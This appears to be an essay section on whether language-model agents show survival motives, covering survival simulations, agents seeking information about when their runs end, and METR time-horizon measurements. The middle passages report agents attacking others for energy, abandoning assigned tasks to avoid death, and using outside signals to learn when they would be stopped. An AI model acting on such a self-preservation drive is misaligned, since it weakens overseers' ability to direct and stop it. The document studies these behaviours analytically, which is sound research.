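In some simulations, an agent has to keep obtaining a resource to continue. Vending-Bench, published by Andon Labs in 2025, gives a language model a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily 2-dollar fee, and the run ends early if it can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Some models made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some then fell into long, irrelevant exchanges and rarely recovered. The failures didn't coincide with the context window filling up.

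The risk of bankruptcy didn't prevent these agents from going wrong. They usually failed because of a false belief, such as thinking that a delivery had arrived, which a stronger wish to stay in business would not have corrected. The models dated from early 2025, so the results don't show what current agents can manage. The experimenters also scored the agents on money, so the agents had an assigned goal and an instrumental reason to stay solvent.

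Lin and colleagues' warehouse simulation sets a similar problem without bankruptcy. An agent manages stock for 24 weeks and tries to make as much money as possible within limits on spending, time and storage that affect each other. For example, holding more stock can raise sales, but it fills the warehouse. The agents' estimates of the storage they would need were mostly better than a simple projection from past use, but their estimates of total spending often weren't.

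*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) provides the most striking evidence for something like a survival motive. Its agents lived on a grid, used up energy, and died when they had none left. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack one another. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others for their energy in more than 80 per cent of cases. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure, and compliance fell from 100 per cent to 33 per cent when the route crossed a lethal zone.

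We would expect an agent with a final concern for survival to give up an assigned task to avoid death. But an agent that cares only about the task could also turn back, because if it expects to die before it reaches the treasure, it loses nothing on the task by doing so. Human stories are also full of characters who refuse to walk into poison, and a model that continues such a story will refuse too. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could count the treasure as delivered even if the agent died immediately afterwards. An agent that cared only about the treasure would then cross the poison.

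If the agents still refused, that would be a real final concern in their behaviour. It would have arisen without any designer building in a need, and it would have made the agents worse at the task.

Agents outside such games have also sought information about their own end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation of agents, apparently from internal runs at OpenAI, that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would stop. That information is useful for almost any task, just as knowing when the conference begins is useful to the Lisbon assistant.

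### How long can an agent work on someone else's task?

Some people who think that agents need motives of their own predict that an agent with assigned goals but no stake in the outcome will drift or give up when working independently on a long enough task. That prediction is testable, and the best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own.

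METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't establish how far beyond that the model's horizon extends.

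All of these models worked on tasks that someone else had set. If assigned goals ruled out work beyond a few minutes or a few hours, the horizon should have stopped rising there, but it kept rising. This is good evidence against the strong form of the prediction. It also suggests that many earlier failures on long tasks came from a lack of skill, because they became less common without anyone giving the models needs of their own.

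However, the horizon measures difficulty better than endurance. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that it uses human working time as a stand-in for difficulty and doesn't track how long the agent itself runs. An agent might finish in one hour a task that takes a person sixteen. Their own results are more direct evidence about persistence, but are mixed. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early 89 per cent of the time, typically after about 30 per cent of the requested period. Astra usually kept going, though sometimes only by rechecking its work or waiting.

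An agent that completes half of such tasks is also far from reliably completing a long project. If a project consisted of five 16-hour tasks and any failure ruined it, an agent with a 50 per cent chance at each would finish about 3 per cent of the time. It would do much better if it could notice and repair failures. A defender of the prediction can therefore still say that projects lasting months will require the agent to have a motive of its own. METR's figures don't rule that out, but they show no limit at which an assigned goal stops working.

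Even a time horizon of a year would not mean that an agent had gained any goal autonomy. In every METR run, a person chose the task, described it and decided what would count as success. An agent that set the task aside to work on something it judged more worthwhile would score zero.
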